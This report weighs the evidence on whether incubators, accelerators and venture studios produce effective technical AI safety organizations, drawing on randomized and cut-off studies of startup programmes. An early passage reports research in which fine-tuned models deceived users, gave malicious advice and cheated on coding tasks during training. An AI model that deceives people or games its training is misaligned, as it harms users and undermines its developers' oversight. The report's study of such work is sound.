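# Can incubation reliably produce effective technical AI safety organizations?

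## What incubation is and what it would mean for it to work

An incubator is a programme that helps people start an organization. It picks promising founders, often introduces them to one another, and supports them with training, advice and a little money until they can raise more. Business incubators have existed for decades. Since 2024, several programmes have tried to incubate technical AI safety organizations, meaning nonprofits or companies whose main work is alignment research, evaluations, or tools that make AI systems safer.

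Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Owain Evans directs Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that does this work. In one project, he and his colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes that users had not requested and were not told about. The model then deceived people, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The misbehaviour did not appear when the team repeated the training with secure code. Evans calls the effect emergent misalignment, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had since studied it further. The Anthropic group found similar misbehaviour in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training that closely resembled the company's ordinary training.

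An evaluation organization tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports what it finds. METR, also a nonprofit, ran a pilot in early 2026 to assess the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also checks what companies write about themselves. After reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version accordingly. By October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

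One reason to want more such organizations is that somebody will have to test AI companies' models. Six large AI companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Not every consultancy can do this work. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they test.

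The other part of the case is that the field has more capable people than places for them. A founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argued this soon after starting it, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. The essay estimates that there are 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, depending on where one sets the bar. The founder was guessing from hiring rounds and conversations, and admitted that the estimate had no solid method behind it and that someone who had just founded an organization was bound to be biased. A leader of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, made a related case in November 2025 in *AI safety undervalues founders*. It reported that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. New groups also need years to earn the trust of policymakers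 and AI companies, and *We need unhobbled donors* argues that there may not be many years to spare.

One critic, replying to the MATS leader, agreed that many more people should found organizations but thought unused talent was a weak reason for it, since anyone who simply wants the field to be bigger can join one of the large existing employers.

### Incubators, accelerators and venture studios

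These programmes are named inconsistently. In startup research, an incubator traditionally means shared offices at low rent, with occasional advice, where a young firm stays for one to five years. Cohen and Hochberg (2014) complain in *Accelerating Startups* that some programmes with "accelerator" in their names are really incubators of this older sort. In AI safety, the word incubator usually means something more active, closer to matchmaking. What a programme supplies and when it gets involved are therefore more useful to know than what it is called.

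| | Incubator (as in AI safety) | Accelerator | Venture studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Before the organization exists | When a young organization already has a team | Before the idea has founders |
| Idea | The founders', often still rough | The team's own | Usually the studio's |
| Founders | Helps them find each other | Arrive together | Recruited by the studio |
| Training | Advice while they plan and test the partnership | A short, intense course with many mentors | Work alongside the studio's staff |
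| Money | A stipend or first grant | A small investment or stipend | Early development costs, for a large share of ownership |
| Introductions | First funders | Investors, often at a public pitch day | Later investors |

Catalyze Impact's programme illustrates the first column. Catalyze Impact describes one round in which participants first worked online on joint projects to find out whether they wanted to found something together. Pairs who did, and whom the programme judged a good fit, then spent a month in London with mentors, a stipend on request and introductions to a group of seed funders. The programme looked for both technical people and organizers who could handle finance, hiring and contracts, because few applicants are good at both kinds of work.

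An accelerator runs a course of about three months for a cohort, a group of teams that enter and leave together. The first, Y Combinator, opened in 2005. In 2012 American accelerators typically paid a team about $23,000 and took about 6% of the company. Cohen and Hochberg consider the fixed end date the most important feature, because it pushes teams to face investors and customers early instead of staying protected in the programme.

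A venture studio is the most hands-on form of incubation. *Is a Venture Studio Right for You* (Blank, 2023) describes a company that develops startups in-house, drops most of its ideas, and finds entrepreneurs to take over the rest. In *Venture Studios*, Moiana, Ghezzi and Rangone interviewed 14 studios in Italy and concluded that a studio is a co-founder, which is why it keeps a co-founder's share or more. Studios in their sample kept between 10% and 90% of the new company.

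These differences affect how success rates are calculated. Blank writes that startups from studios succeed more often than startups from accelerators. But a studio discards its bad ideas before anyone counts them as startups, while an accelerator has to count every team it admitted. This difference in counting could explain some of the gap.

### From applicant to used result

For an incubation programme to make AI systems safer, several things must happen in sequence, and the programme can fail at any step. People apply, and the programme admits some of them. Some of the admitted teams survive, meaning they are still operating at a stated time after entry. Some survivors produce research, tests or tools. Finally, somebody uses some of that output. For example, another laboratory builds on a finding, or a company changes a risk report because of a review.

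For this report, an organization is effective if others use its work to make AI safer than it would otherwise have been. That is hard to observe and can take years, so programmes tend to report things that are easier to count, especially how many of their organizations still exist and how much money these have raised.

Survival is a poor measure of effectiveness. A group with enough money to operate for eighteen months will still exist after a year, however good or bad its research is. Closing can also be the right decision. Cohen and Hochberg point out that an accelerator may lead a weak venture to close sooner, which is a benefit if its founders move on to something better. A programme that did this well would look bad if judged by its survival rate.

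Money raised is a flawed measure of success for different reasons. A business that sells to customers gets at least some evidence of usefulness from its revenue, but an alignment research group gets its money mostly from donors, who do not use the research and may find it hard to judge. Where there are paying customers, they may want the wrong thing. A critic replying to *AI safety undervalues founders* expected that young people encouraged to start an "AI safety" organization would often end up building training environments to sell to the big AI companies, and guessed, without much confidence, that this would make matters worse. Such a company could still raise plenty of money. Incubators also introduce their teams to funders, so if those teams raise more than others, the introductions worked, but this is little evidence that the research is good.

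### The gain from a programme

Suppose that a programme admits N teams. Let p be the chance that a team survives and q the chance that a surviving organization is effective. The programme should then expect Npq effective organizations. Some of these might have appeared without it, so let p₀ and q₀ be the same two chances for the same teams had they never entered. The gain is

N(pq − p₀q₀).

For example, four of ten teams might survive without the programme, and one of those four might be effective, so p₀ is 0.4 and q₀ is 0.25. With the programme, eight survive. If one of the four extra survivors is effective, q stays at 0.25 and the programme adds one effective organization. If none of them is, q drops to 0.125 and the programme adds no effective organizations, even though it doubles survival.

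The terms with a subscript zero describe the counterfactual, what would have happened without the programme, and most of the disagreement about incubators is about them. One common objection is that great founders manage without help, which would mean that p₀q₀ is nearly as large as pq for the teams a programme most wants to admit. The MATS leader replies that Y Combinator "has produced some great startups". That doesn't settle the question, because Y Combinator also has its pick of applicants. The programme effect is the difference a programme makes to a given team. The selection effect is the part of the programme's apparent success that comes from having admitted stronger teams. A list of famous graduates could reflect either effect or both.

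Founders could also have done other useful work. If the programme leads each team to give up work worth w, measured in effective organizations, the gain shrinks by Nw. In the example above, the gain of one organization would be cancelled if ten teams each gave up work worth a tenth of an effective organization. Closing a weak organization quickly reduces w because its founders return to other work sooner, though it adds nothing to pq.

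The Apollo founder argues in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that w is close to zero, since many of the people a new organization would employ could not otherwise contribute. Some would otherwise take jobs making AI more capable, in which case w could be negative. I think this argument is more convincing for junior staff than for founders.

The same essay concedes that people who can both build an organization and steer a research agenda may be rare, and that the big AI companies usually hire people who have led research. Someone like that gives up a lot by founding an organization that fails.

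The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how much results vary between cohorts. Suppose two incubators have each run five cohorts of ten teams and produced five effective organizations. One had a single success in every cohort, while the other had all five in its first cohort and none since. Both average one success per ten teams, but only the first is reliable, in the sense of succeeding at a predictable rate across cohorts. A reliable rate need not be high, because a funder can plan around one success in ten if it holds for every cohort.

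With cohorts this small, luck makes reliability hard to judge. If every team has a one-in-ten chance of becoming effective, a cohort of ten will contain no effective organization about 35% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. A single cohort's results are therefore weak evidence of whether a programme works. The average over many programmes is also a poor guide to any particular one. Across the American accelerators in Cohen and Hochberg's 2012 data, the share of graduates that raised at least $350,000 within a year ranged from 5% to 78%.

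### How studies estimate the counterfactual

Nobody can observe how the same team does both with and without a programme, so studies of incubation differ mainly in what they substitute for the outcome they can't observe.

In a randomized trial, a lottery decides which of the suitable applicants get in. Those admitted and those turned away then differ only by chance, which removes the selection effect. The main weakness is that a trial needs about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of effective organizations. An incubator that admits ten teams at a time would need twenty cohorts. Trials therefore tend to study large business programmes and outcomes that are more common or quicker to measure.

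A comparison around an admission cut-off uses the scores that judges give to applicants. If the programme admits everyone above a certain score, teams just above and just below that score should be nearly alike, so if those just above it are later clearly more successful, the programme is probably the cause. This directly estimates the programme's effect only on borderline teams. The effect on the strongest applicants could be smaller, because they may need the programme least, or larger, because they may be best able to use it.

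Matched comparisons pair each admitted team with an outside team that looks similar on paper, for instance in age, field and earlier funding. They are cheaper, but they can go wrong whenever the judges saw something missing from the data, such as determination or a better idea. One early study that Cohen and Hochberg describe compared startups from Y Combinator and Techstars with similar startups that had raised money from individual investors. The accelerator startups had founders from more elite universities, so the match was imperfect. Another study included only startups that eventually raised venture capital, so it could show whether accelerators help startups raise it sooner, but not whether they help more startups raise it at all.

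A self-reported count is a programme's own tally of organizations launched, still operating or funded. It has no comparison group, and the programme decides what to count. Cohen and Hochberg found that accelerators collected little organized data and that public databases were patchy. They also cite a theoretical paper arguing that an accelerator that owns part of its startups has a reason to keep bad news about them quiet. The US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Innovation Accelerators* (2014) likewise warns that robust measures of accelerators' effectiveness are scarce, and that accelerators are not guaranteed to succeed.

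Case reports follow one organization closely, so they can show how help reached a founder, which a percentage cannot. For example, the MATS leader recalls in *AI safety undervalues founders* that expanding MATS would probably have been hard without the connections a workshop provided in the winter of 2021–22. This is a believable account of a programme effect. But people tell such stories about organizations that did well, and a founder who got nothing from the same workshop has no reason to write about it.

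## Randomized trials of founder training

AI safety incubators admit too few teams for a randomized trial, so the experimental evidence on training founders comes from startups. One large trial that lasted several years found that training made startups more likely to close.

### A course that led startups to close

Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Quit?*, recruited 553 science and technology startups from 12 co-working spaces in American cities, including Boston, Austin, Houston and St. Louis. None had raised venture capital or other institutional money. At each site, the researchers used a lottery to choose which startups to offer a course of six four-hour sessions over six weeks. The course condensed what business schools and accelerators teach, including how to judge whether people want a product and how fast a startup must grow to attract its next investors. The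 control group got no course. Every startup received $1,000 and agreed to answer a survey every six months.

The researchers ran a separate lottery at each site, so trained and untrained startups faced the same local economy. They also shared an office, so untrained founders may have learned some of the course material from trained ones. That would make the measured effects smaller than the true effects.

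After three years, 34% of the control startups were still operating, compared with 26% of the trained ones. Trained startups closed about 105 days sooner on average, and the gap was visible within about a year.

Bailey and colleagues also estimated that training raised the hazard of closing by 57–61%. This hazard is the rate at which startups that are still open close at any given time. For example, if 3% of the open control startups close in a month, about 4.8% of the open trained startups would close.

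These are intent-to-treat estimates, which compare every startup offered the course with every startup not offered it, whether or not anyone attended. Comparing only those who attended would undo the random assignment, since keen founders might have done better anyway. Most founders did attend, and the researchers' lottery-based estimate of the effect of attending at least one session was somewhat larger.

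A later version of the paper (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2026) has different survival figures but the same 553 startups and main conclusions. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Startup training was followed by more closures and stronger funding results* that 41% of trained startups and 56% of controls were still operating after three years, and that trained startups closed about 99 days sooner. Nordqvist gives no reason for the revision. The researchers may have changed how they dated closures, some of which they had inferred from employees' LinkedIn profiles.

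The revised survival figures fit the earlier hazard estimate better than the draft's do. If the hazard for trained startups were about 59% higher throughout the three years, a control survival rate of 34% would imply that about 18% of trained startups survived, well below the draft's 26%. A control rate of 56% would imply about 40%, close to the revised 41%. This check is rough because the hazard need not be constant, but it suggests that the draft understated the gap in survival.

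### Did weak ventures quit, or discouraged founders?

Bailey and colleagues think the course helped founders recognize weak ventures and close them sooner ("fast failure"). Alternatively, hearing for six weeks how hard startups are may have discouraged founders, including some whose ventures were good.

Training raised the chance of getting venture capital by 8.5–10 percentage points and the highest number of employees a startup reached by 21–28%. Both estimates include the startups that closed, so they still compare randomly assigned groups. If the course had only discouraged people, fewer trained startups should have raised money. In the 2026 version, surviving trained startups also had higher revenue than surviving controls, but comparing only survivors loses the benefit of random assignment. The revenue difference could appear even if the course did nothing except persuade the weakest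 teams to leave.

The funding result also means that quitting can't explain all of the course's effect. Closing a startup doesn't help it raise money, so the course must have helped some startups raise money they would otherwise have missed. Those startups may have become better companies, or their founders may just have learned what investors want to hear, since the course covered the growth that investors look for. Headcount doesn't show which, because a startup that raises more money can hire more people whether or not its product is good.

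The course could therefore have helped some founders while discouraging others whose ventures were sound. Independent ratings made before the course would help rule this out by showing whether the ventures that closed were the low-rated ones. The indirect evidence leans towards fast failure. Small funding rounds were rarer among the trained startups, as expected if marginal ventures had dropped out. Training also had less effect on closures when a founder had a degree from a top-ten school, but such a degree is a crude sign of quality, and the result came from an exploratory search through many traits.

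Other results fit both explanations. Trained founders were less likely to pivot, or make a major change to the product, customers or business model. They seem to have closed their startups instead, although the difference in pivoting is no longer statistically clear in most models that account for closures. After closing, they were 9.2–11 percentage points less likely to start another company straight away. They may have held back because they had learned what a good venture requires or because they had lost heart.

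Two non-randomized studies had results similar to the trial's. Howell found that negative feedback made founders of new ventures more likely to abandon them, and Yu found that firms in accelerators closed earlier than comparable firms. Fast failure is a more plausible explanation than general discouragement, but Bailey and colleagues accept that some of the ventures that closed early might have succeeded. They add that a policymaker who mainly wants more innovation might prefer every startup to carry on, even if many founders waste their time.

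### What fast failure is worth

The formula from the previous section, N(pq − p₀q₀), shows how a programme can lower survival and still increase the number of effective organizations. Suppose 100 teams enter a programme that reduces survival as much as the course did in the 2024 draft, from 34 teams to 26. The trial didn't measure effectiveness in the sense used here, so the shares of effective survivors below are invented.

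| | Survivors | Share of survivors that are effective | Effective organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 34 | 10% | 3.4 |
| Extra closures fall on good and bad teams alike | 26 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Only ineffective teams close early | 26 | 13.1% | 3.4 |
| Weak teams close and some others improve | 26 | 15% | 3.9 |

In the last row, the programme adds half an effective organization. If the effective share is only 13.1%, it adds none, because 26 × 0.131 is 3.4, the same as without the programme. Below that share, the programme reduces the number of effective organizations. The break-even share is similar under the revised survival rates. With 41 survivors instead of 56, the effective share has to rise from 10% to 13.7% to break even.

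Fast failure doesn't increase the number of effective organizations, even if every extra closure is of an organization that would never have been effective. It raises their share of the surviving organizations only because fewer failures remain. To increase the number, a programme must also improve some of the remaining teams, and a higher success rate among survivors doesn't show that it did.

Fast failure by itself lowers w, the value of the other work that teams give up. If about 70 of the 100 teams close, each 105 days sooner than it would have, the founders get back about 20 team-years. The value of that time depends on what they do next. It may be useful if a good researcher returns to a laboratory early, but probably not if a founder spends it looking for a job.

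The calculation also treats all effective organizations as equal. If one organization in a hundred does most of the good, closing that one by mistake could outweigh everything gained from closing weak ones. A funder cannot judge this risk from an average effect on survival.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The *Learning to Quit?* trial compared a whole course with no course, so it can't show which lessons led founders to quit. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) isolated one lesson that might have this effect. It pooled four trials with a total of 759 firms. Each trial compared two versions of the same course, only one of which taught founders to test their ideas as scientists do.

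Both groups had the same number of sessions, and each instructor taught both versions. Everyone learned to map a business model on one page, interview customers and run experiments. Control founders could use these tools as they saw fit. Treated founders had to set out a theory of why their business would work, derive predictions from it, test them and revise their beliefs.

One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers knew little about technology and only wanted their particular problem solved. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as the solution for a specific device and others simply as memory cards. The cards with a named device sold much better, and memory cards grew to about a third of his business.

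Research assistants phoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. During that time, 34% of firms dropped their projects. Scientific training raised the probability of dropping a project by 9.8 percentage points, and founders who received it dropped theirs about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The table gives the effects in each trial. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

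| Trial | Firms | Effect on dropping the project | Effect on average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.647) | +€10,799 (p = 0.125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.044) | +€1,517 (p = 0.136) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.084) | +€3,254 (p = 0.027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.035) | +€12,228 (p = 0.164) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | +€6,999 (p = 0.030) |

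These four trials are rare evidence on whether founder training has a repeatable effect. Founders in the treatment group quit more often in all four, even though the later trials included technology firms in Turin and more established small firms in London. The 2016 trial was too small to detect the effect on its own. However, the people who designed the original trial also helped run the repeats, and the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replication attempts, lists no replication of the pooled study.

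The evidence for a gain in revenue is weaker. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned €1.49 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that firm raises the average of whichever group it was in by roughly €3,900, more than half the estimated effect.

In the 2016 trial, treated firms made radical pivots (major changes to what they offered or to whom) more often than control firms, but none of the later trials clearly showed this. In the pooled data, treated firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 percentage points less likely to pivot more than twice. Someone relying on the 2016 trial alone would have expected more pivots and might have missed the effect on quitting.

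Camuffo and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A founder commits to an idea if its estimated chance of success exceeds some threshold. Otherwise the founder pivots to another idea that looks likely to pass, or quits if there isn't one. Scientific training should reduce quitting by helping founders find better ideas, but increase it by making them more doubtful. Since quitting rose, the researchers infer that doubt had the larger effect.

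They regard this as an improvement because founders are often overconfident and waste years on bad ideas. But more demanding founders will also reject some good ideas, and nobody followed the abandoned projects to see what they would have become. The training may also help AI safety founders who come from research less, as they should already know how to test a hypothesis. Even among these business founders, it raised a 0-to-5 score for scientific decision-making by only about 0.3.

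### Holding founders to their plans

Accelerators also hold regular meetings where founders report their progress. Earlier research on Start-Up Chile, a large accelerator, suggested that this accountability might explain why such programmes help. In *Structured Accountability and New Venture Performance*, Leatherbee, Gonzalez-Uribe and Kausel (2024) tested the idea on 361 Start-Up Chile ventures.

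All the ventures had monthly meetings during the six-month programme, alternately with a panel of industry experts and with a small group of other founders. At these meetings, treated founders also had to say which key tasks they needed to work on before the next meeting and how they had got on with the tasks they promised last time.

In Innovation Growth Lab's *Should entrepreneurs be supervised?* (2022), control founders committed to 1.4 tasks per session without being asked. The questions led treated founders to commit to about 2.8 times as many, but their ventures performed no better on average.

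The trial could have missed a small benefit. Its registration, *Study of the effectiveness of acceleration mechanisms for start-ups* (Garg, 2016), gives 0.33 standard deviations as the smallest effect that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting. For an outcome that half of the ventures achieve, such as surviving to a given date, that is a difference of about 16 percentage points, and an improvement half that size would still be very valuable to an incubator.

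The average may also combine benefits for some founders with harm to others. Innovation Growth Lab's *Better flee from freedom?* (2023) reported that accountability greatly helped founders with less formal education, and that it harmed highly educated founders or at best did nothing for them. The more cautious 2024 version calls the evidence suggestive and describes highly educated founders as "at least unaffected". The researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the results, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, monthly check-ins are unlikely to help AI safety incubators much, because their founders tend to be highly educated.

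Founders wanted the opposite of what seemed to help them. Highly educated founders asked for more accountability, while less educated founders, who appeared to benefit from it, wanted less. An incubator can survey its graduates to learn whether they liked the programme, but their answers are poor evidence that it improved their organizations.

### From parts of a programme to a whole one

None of these trials tested anything like a complete AI safety incubator. Bailey and colleagues avoided sites that offered funding or structured programmes, so their course lacked an accelerator's mentors, investors and pitch day. Camuffo and colleagues trained their control groups too, so they measured the difference between styles of teaching, not the effect of training compared with no training. In the Chilean trial, both groups were already in an accelerator.

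All the ventures also existed before the trials began. A successful AI safety incubator may contribute most by creating organizations that would not otherwise exist, and a trial with existing startups can't measure that. These results therefore neither support nor weaken the case for matching founders or giving them their first grant.

Location is another problem, because several AI safety organizations, including Truthful AI in Berkeley, are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Bailey and colleagues left out. They excluded it because founders there already had so many courses, support organizations and startup contacts. A Bay Area founder turned away by an incubator can find much of the same advice elsewhere, so a course like this one would probably make less difference there than it did in Houston or St. Louis.

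## Comparisons of accepted and nearly accepted startups

Accelerators rarely choose startups by lottery, so researchers look for cases where admission was close to random. The most useful comparison is between teams that were barely admitted and teams that narrowly missed admission. It can test a complete programme, including its mentors, money and introductions, which the trials of founder training did not do.

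### How an admission line removes the selection effect

Teams just above and just below the acceptance cutoff should be nearly alike, so a clear difference in their later results probably comes from the programme. This holds only if nobody manipulated the ranking, so researchers check that first. If judges could push their friends over the cutoff, unusually many teams would be just above it and unusually few just below. Researchers also check that the two groups were similar before the programme, such as in founders' age and earlier funding. Then they measure how much the outcome jumps at the cutoff.

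If some teams above the line decline their places and others from below take them, the difference in outcomes has to be divided by the difference in participation rates. For example, suppose 30% of teams just above the line later raise money, compared with 20% just below, but being above the line raises the chance of taking part by only 50 percentage points. The whole 10-point difference then comes from half of the teams, so the estimated effect on those teams is 10/0.5, or 20 points. The less the line affects who takes part, the more this division magnifies chance differences.

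The estimate covers only borderline teams, because no rejected team resembles the strongest applicants. This is what an incubator needs to decide whether to admit two more teams, but a funder deciding whether the incubator should exist needs to know its effect on all of its teams, including the strongest, which may produce most of the value.

### Cash, desks and schooling in Chile

Start-Up Chile, the government accelerator that later hosted the accountability trial, gives each startup about $40,000 and six months of shared office space without taking ownership. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied seven cohorts with 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board at the time.

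The programme had one admission cutoff for the money and office space and another for a small entrepreneurship school within it, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. For the money and office space, three to five outside judges scored each application, and a government committee usually admitted the top 100. Because the committee made exceptions for very young startups and some successful applicants declined, ranking above this cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

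Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than other applicants to raise money afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure. However, when they compared startups just above and just below the admission cutoff, they found no clear effect on fundraising, headcount or survival. One explanation is that most of the 5.6-point gap arose because the programme picked startups that would have raised money anyway. Another is that cash and space helped strong startups more than those near the cutoff.

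The lack of a measured effect at the acceptance cutoff is weaker evidence than it may seem. Participation rose by 16 percentage points at the cutoff, so a chance difference of one point between the startups on either side would look like an effect of about six points. The researchers calculated that most versions of their analysis had enough data to find an effect. They also argued that a lack of data was an unlikely explanation because the estimates were positive in some versions and negative in others, but imprecise estimates can also vary in this way. Cash and workspace probably didn't have a large effect on these startups, though they may have helped a little.

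Two months into the programme, startups could compete for a place in the school with a five-minute pitch. About 15 in each cohort got in. They had half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, met prominent visitors, and appeared in the programme's publicity. Staff generally rejected startups whose pitches scored below 3.6, although this was never a formal rule. Scoring above 3.6 raised the chance of getting a place by about 52 percentage points, making this a much sharper cutoff than the first.

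For startups near the admission cutoff, the school raised the chance of getting further funding by 21 percentage points. Average capital raised went from about $37,000 to $112,000, and average headcount from 0.9 to 1.8. Survival did not change. Startups on both sides of the cutoff already had the cash and office space, so these gains came from adding the school.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. Of the 276 startups that pitched, only 59 attended the school. Removing one influential startup raised the p-value from 0.074 to 0.115 for the chance of raising money and from 0.095 to 0.160 for headcount. The 21-point effect is more than twice the 9.1-point difference between all schooled and unschooled participants. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee suggest that startups near the line gained more because high scorers already knew much of what the school offered. In a sample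 this small, chance could also have inflated the estimate.

The school may have made founders better at their work, or a place in it may have persuaded investors that a startup was good. The study can't separate these explanations. In the later trial at Start-Up Chile, extra questions about founders' plans made no difference on average, which suggests that accountability wasn't the main reason for the school's effect.

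### Four cohorts at leading American accelerators

*Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) uses confidential admission records from three well-regarded American accelerators, covering four cohorts from 2011 and 2012. Of more than 3,100 applicants, 45 were accepted and 217 were "almost accepted", meaning they got through most of the selection process, usually including an in-person interview.

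These accelerators didn't rank their finalists, so the researchers couldn't compare ventures just above and just below a cutoff. Instead, they estimated each venture's chance of being accepted, p, from its web traffic and its founders' education, jobs and earlier fundraising. They weighted accepted ventures by 1/p and almost accepted ones by 1/(1 − p). An accepted venture with a one-in-five chance counted five times, while an almost accepted venture with the same chance counted 1.25 times. This weighting makes the two groups more alike in every trait the researchers recorded.

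The table shows the estimated effect of taking part in each cohort, two to three years later for most outcomes and one year later for web traffic. The letters stand for accelerators whose names are confidential.

| Cohort | Operating or acquired | More than ten employees* | Money raised | Web traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2012 | +26 points | +75 points | +171% | +917% |
| E, 2012 | +32 points | +31 points | +47% | +705% |
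| X, 2012 | +35 points | No clear effect | +47% | +88% |
| E, 2011 | +21 points | No clear effect | No clear effect | −33% |

*Among ventures still operating and not acquired.

Accelerator E's 2011 cohort raised no more money than the ventures it had almost accepted, and had a third less web traffic. Yet the accelerator seemed to help its 2012 cohort a great deal. Its directors thought the programme had been getting stronger, which may be true. But the cohorts averaged about 11 ventures, so one or two very successful ventures could change a cohort's results. The statistical tests also treat the data as only eight groups, the accepted and almost accepted ventures for each of four cohorts. With so few groups, such tests usually make results look more certain than they are.

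Some selection effect may also remain. Among finalists, having previously raised venture capital increased the chance of acceptance from about 14% to 69%, so selection in the last round was far from random. Weighting can correct for earlier fundraising, which was in the data, but not for unrecorded qualities that made a founder impress the interviewers.

### Learning, sorting and signalling

Hallen and colleagues tried to find out why the accelerated ventures did better. One possible explanation is sorting, their term for a selection effect in which strong startups and strong accelerators choose each other. Another is signalling, in which investors take a place in a famous accelerator as evidence that a startup is good, even if the programme teaches it nothing. The accelerators themselves attributed the difference to learning.

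The researchers reasoned that a signal should matter most when investors know little else about a venture, so if signalling explained the gains, ventures with an experienced founder or plenty of web traffic should have gained less. Instead, having a founder who had started a company before was associated with an 89% larger effect on money raised, and ventures with more web traffic also gained more. This is evidence against signalling, but not decisive evidence, because experienced founders might be better at using a famous name to attract investment.

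Founders in the accelerators were also more likely to leave other jobs to work on their ventures full-time. Neither this nor changes to the ventures' websites seemed to explain the better results.

More direct evidence for learning came from about 70 interviews at eight accelerators. One founder described "six meetings a day, six days a week, for six weeks". At one accelerator, founders met up to 75 mentors, along with other founders, outside experts and potential customers. Regular check-ins then pushed them to make decisions. Founders got much of this advice before they built anything. One director said the programme deliberately slowed them down to keep them from wasting time on dead ends.

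If learning is the main cause, a new programme could achieve some of the same results by finding good mentors and organizing their time well, though it couldn't copy a reputation that took years to build. The interviews make learning plausible, but people who have spent three months taking advice are likely to believe it helped even if it didn't.

### Closing sooner, or surviving longer

The survival gains in all four cohorts are surprising because training led more startups to close in the *Learning to Quit?* trial. In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Yu (2020) compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that had not been through one. The accelerator companies also closed more often. They closed earlier, and those that closed had raised less money. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported these results.

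Yu's explanation is that accelerators give founders better information about their chances, so failing companies close sooner. The lower spending on failures fits this explanation, but companies that closed early for bad reasons would also have had less time to raise money. The lower spending still saves funders money if the closed companies were weak.

The conflict with Hallen and colleagues' findings may come partly from their choice of accelerators, which were among the best known. Money raised with an accelerator's help can also keep a weak venture going. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the 2011 cohort at accelerator E survived better without raising more. Rejection may also have discouraged some of the almost accepted founders, which would make the accelerators look better. In Chile, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee checked for such discouragement among startups that lost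 the pitch contest and found no sign of it.

Ordinary business incubators, which mainly offer cheap offices and services, also have mixed results and don't reliably produce firms that last. Hallen and colleagues cite two studies in which incubators improved survival. *A control group study of incubators' impact to promote firm survival* (Schwartz, 2013) compared 371 firms from five German incubators with 371 similar firms outside them. The incubated firms were no more likely to survive over the long term, and at three of the five incubators they were significantly less likely to. The study didn't compare firms just above and below an admission cutoff, so weaker firms may have sought out the incubators.

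### Which designs and founders do better

*Poised for growth* (Assenova and Amit, 2024) uses far more data than the earlier studies. It covers 8,580 startups that passed the first round of selection at 408 accelerators worldwide, of which 4,020 took part. Participants were 3.4 percentage points more likely than the others to raise venture capital within about a year, a large difference given that only 3% of the whole sample did so. They also had more revenue and employees.

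The researchers used the same weighting method as Hallen and colleagues, but their comparison startups only had to pass a first screening, which is a much looser standard than nearly getting in. More of the difference could therefore be a selection effect. They found similar results when they narrowed the comparison to startups that reached the final stage.

Assenova and Amit also report that startups did better in longer programmes and in those with pitching events and seed money. Cohorts with founders from varied industries and backgrounds raised more money, while cohorts with deeper expertise earned more revenue. However, the estimates behind these findings are too large to be believable. For example, they estimate that seed money made participants 94.5 percentage points more likely to raise venture capital. About 60% of the programmes provided seed money, so this would mean that roughly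 half of all participants raised venture capital, which is far more than is possible if only 3% of the sample did.

The likely cause is that the statistical model includes a separate term for every programme and every cohort. Those terms absorb anything that all the startups in a cohort share. Seed money is one of those shared features, so almost no data remains for estimating its effect. The raw figures show much weaker patterns. Across the sample, the correlations between raising venture capital and the five programme features studied range from −0.04 to 0.09. The negative correlation is for longer programmes, which do much better in the model's estimates.

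Evidence about which founders benefit is also inconsistent. *Knowledge Complementarity between Seed Investors and Startup Founders* (Santamaria and Breschi) compared accelerated startups with similar ones first funded by ordinary investors, in a sample of 956 teams. Accelerators clearly helped only teams with a specialized technical background and no business education. Other teams saw no significant benefit, presumably because they already knew much of what the programmes taught.

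Strategic Management Explorer describes a larger study of 6,723 startups in 281 accelerators. By contrast, it found that accelerators helped founders with extensive knowledge and experience much more than other founders. Both results could be true if founders need enough experience to use advice but gain little from lessons they have already had. Many AI safety founders have strong technical training and little business education, so they resemble the group that benefited in Santamaria and Breschi's sample. However, much of what accelerators teach such teams is how to find out what customers want, and an alignment research group may have no customers.

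### What the spread means for a new programme

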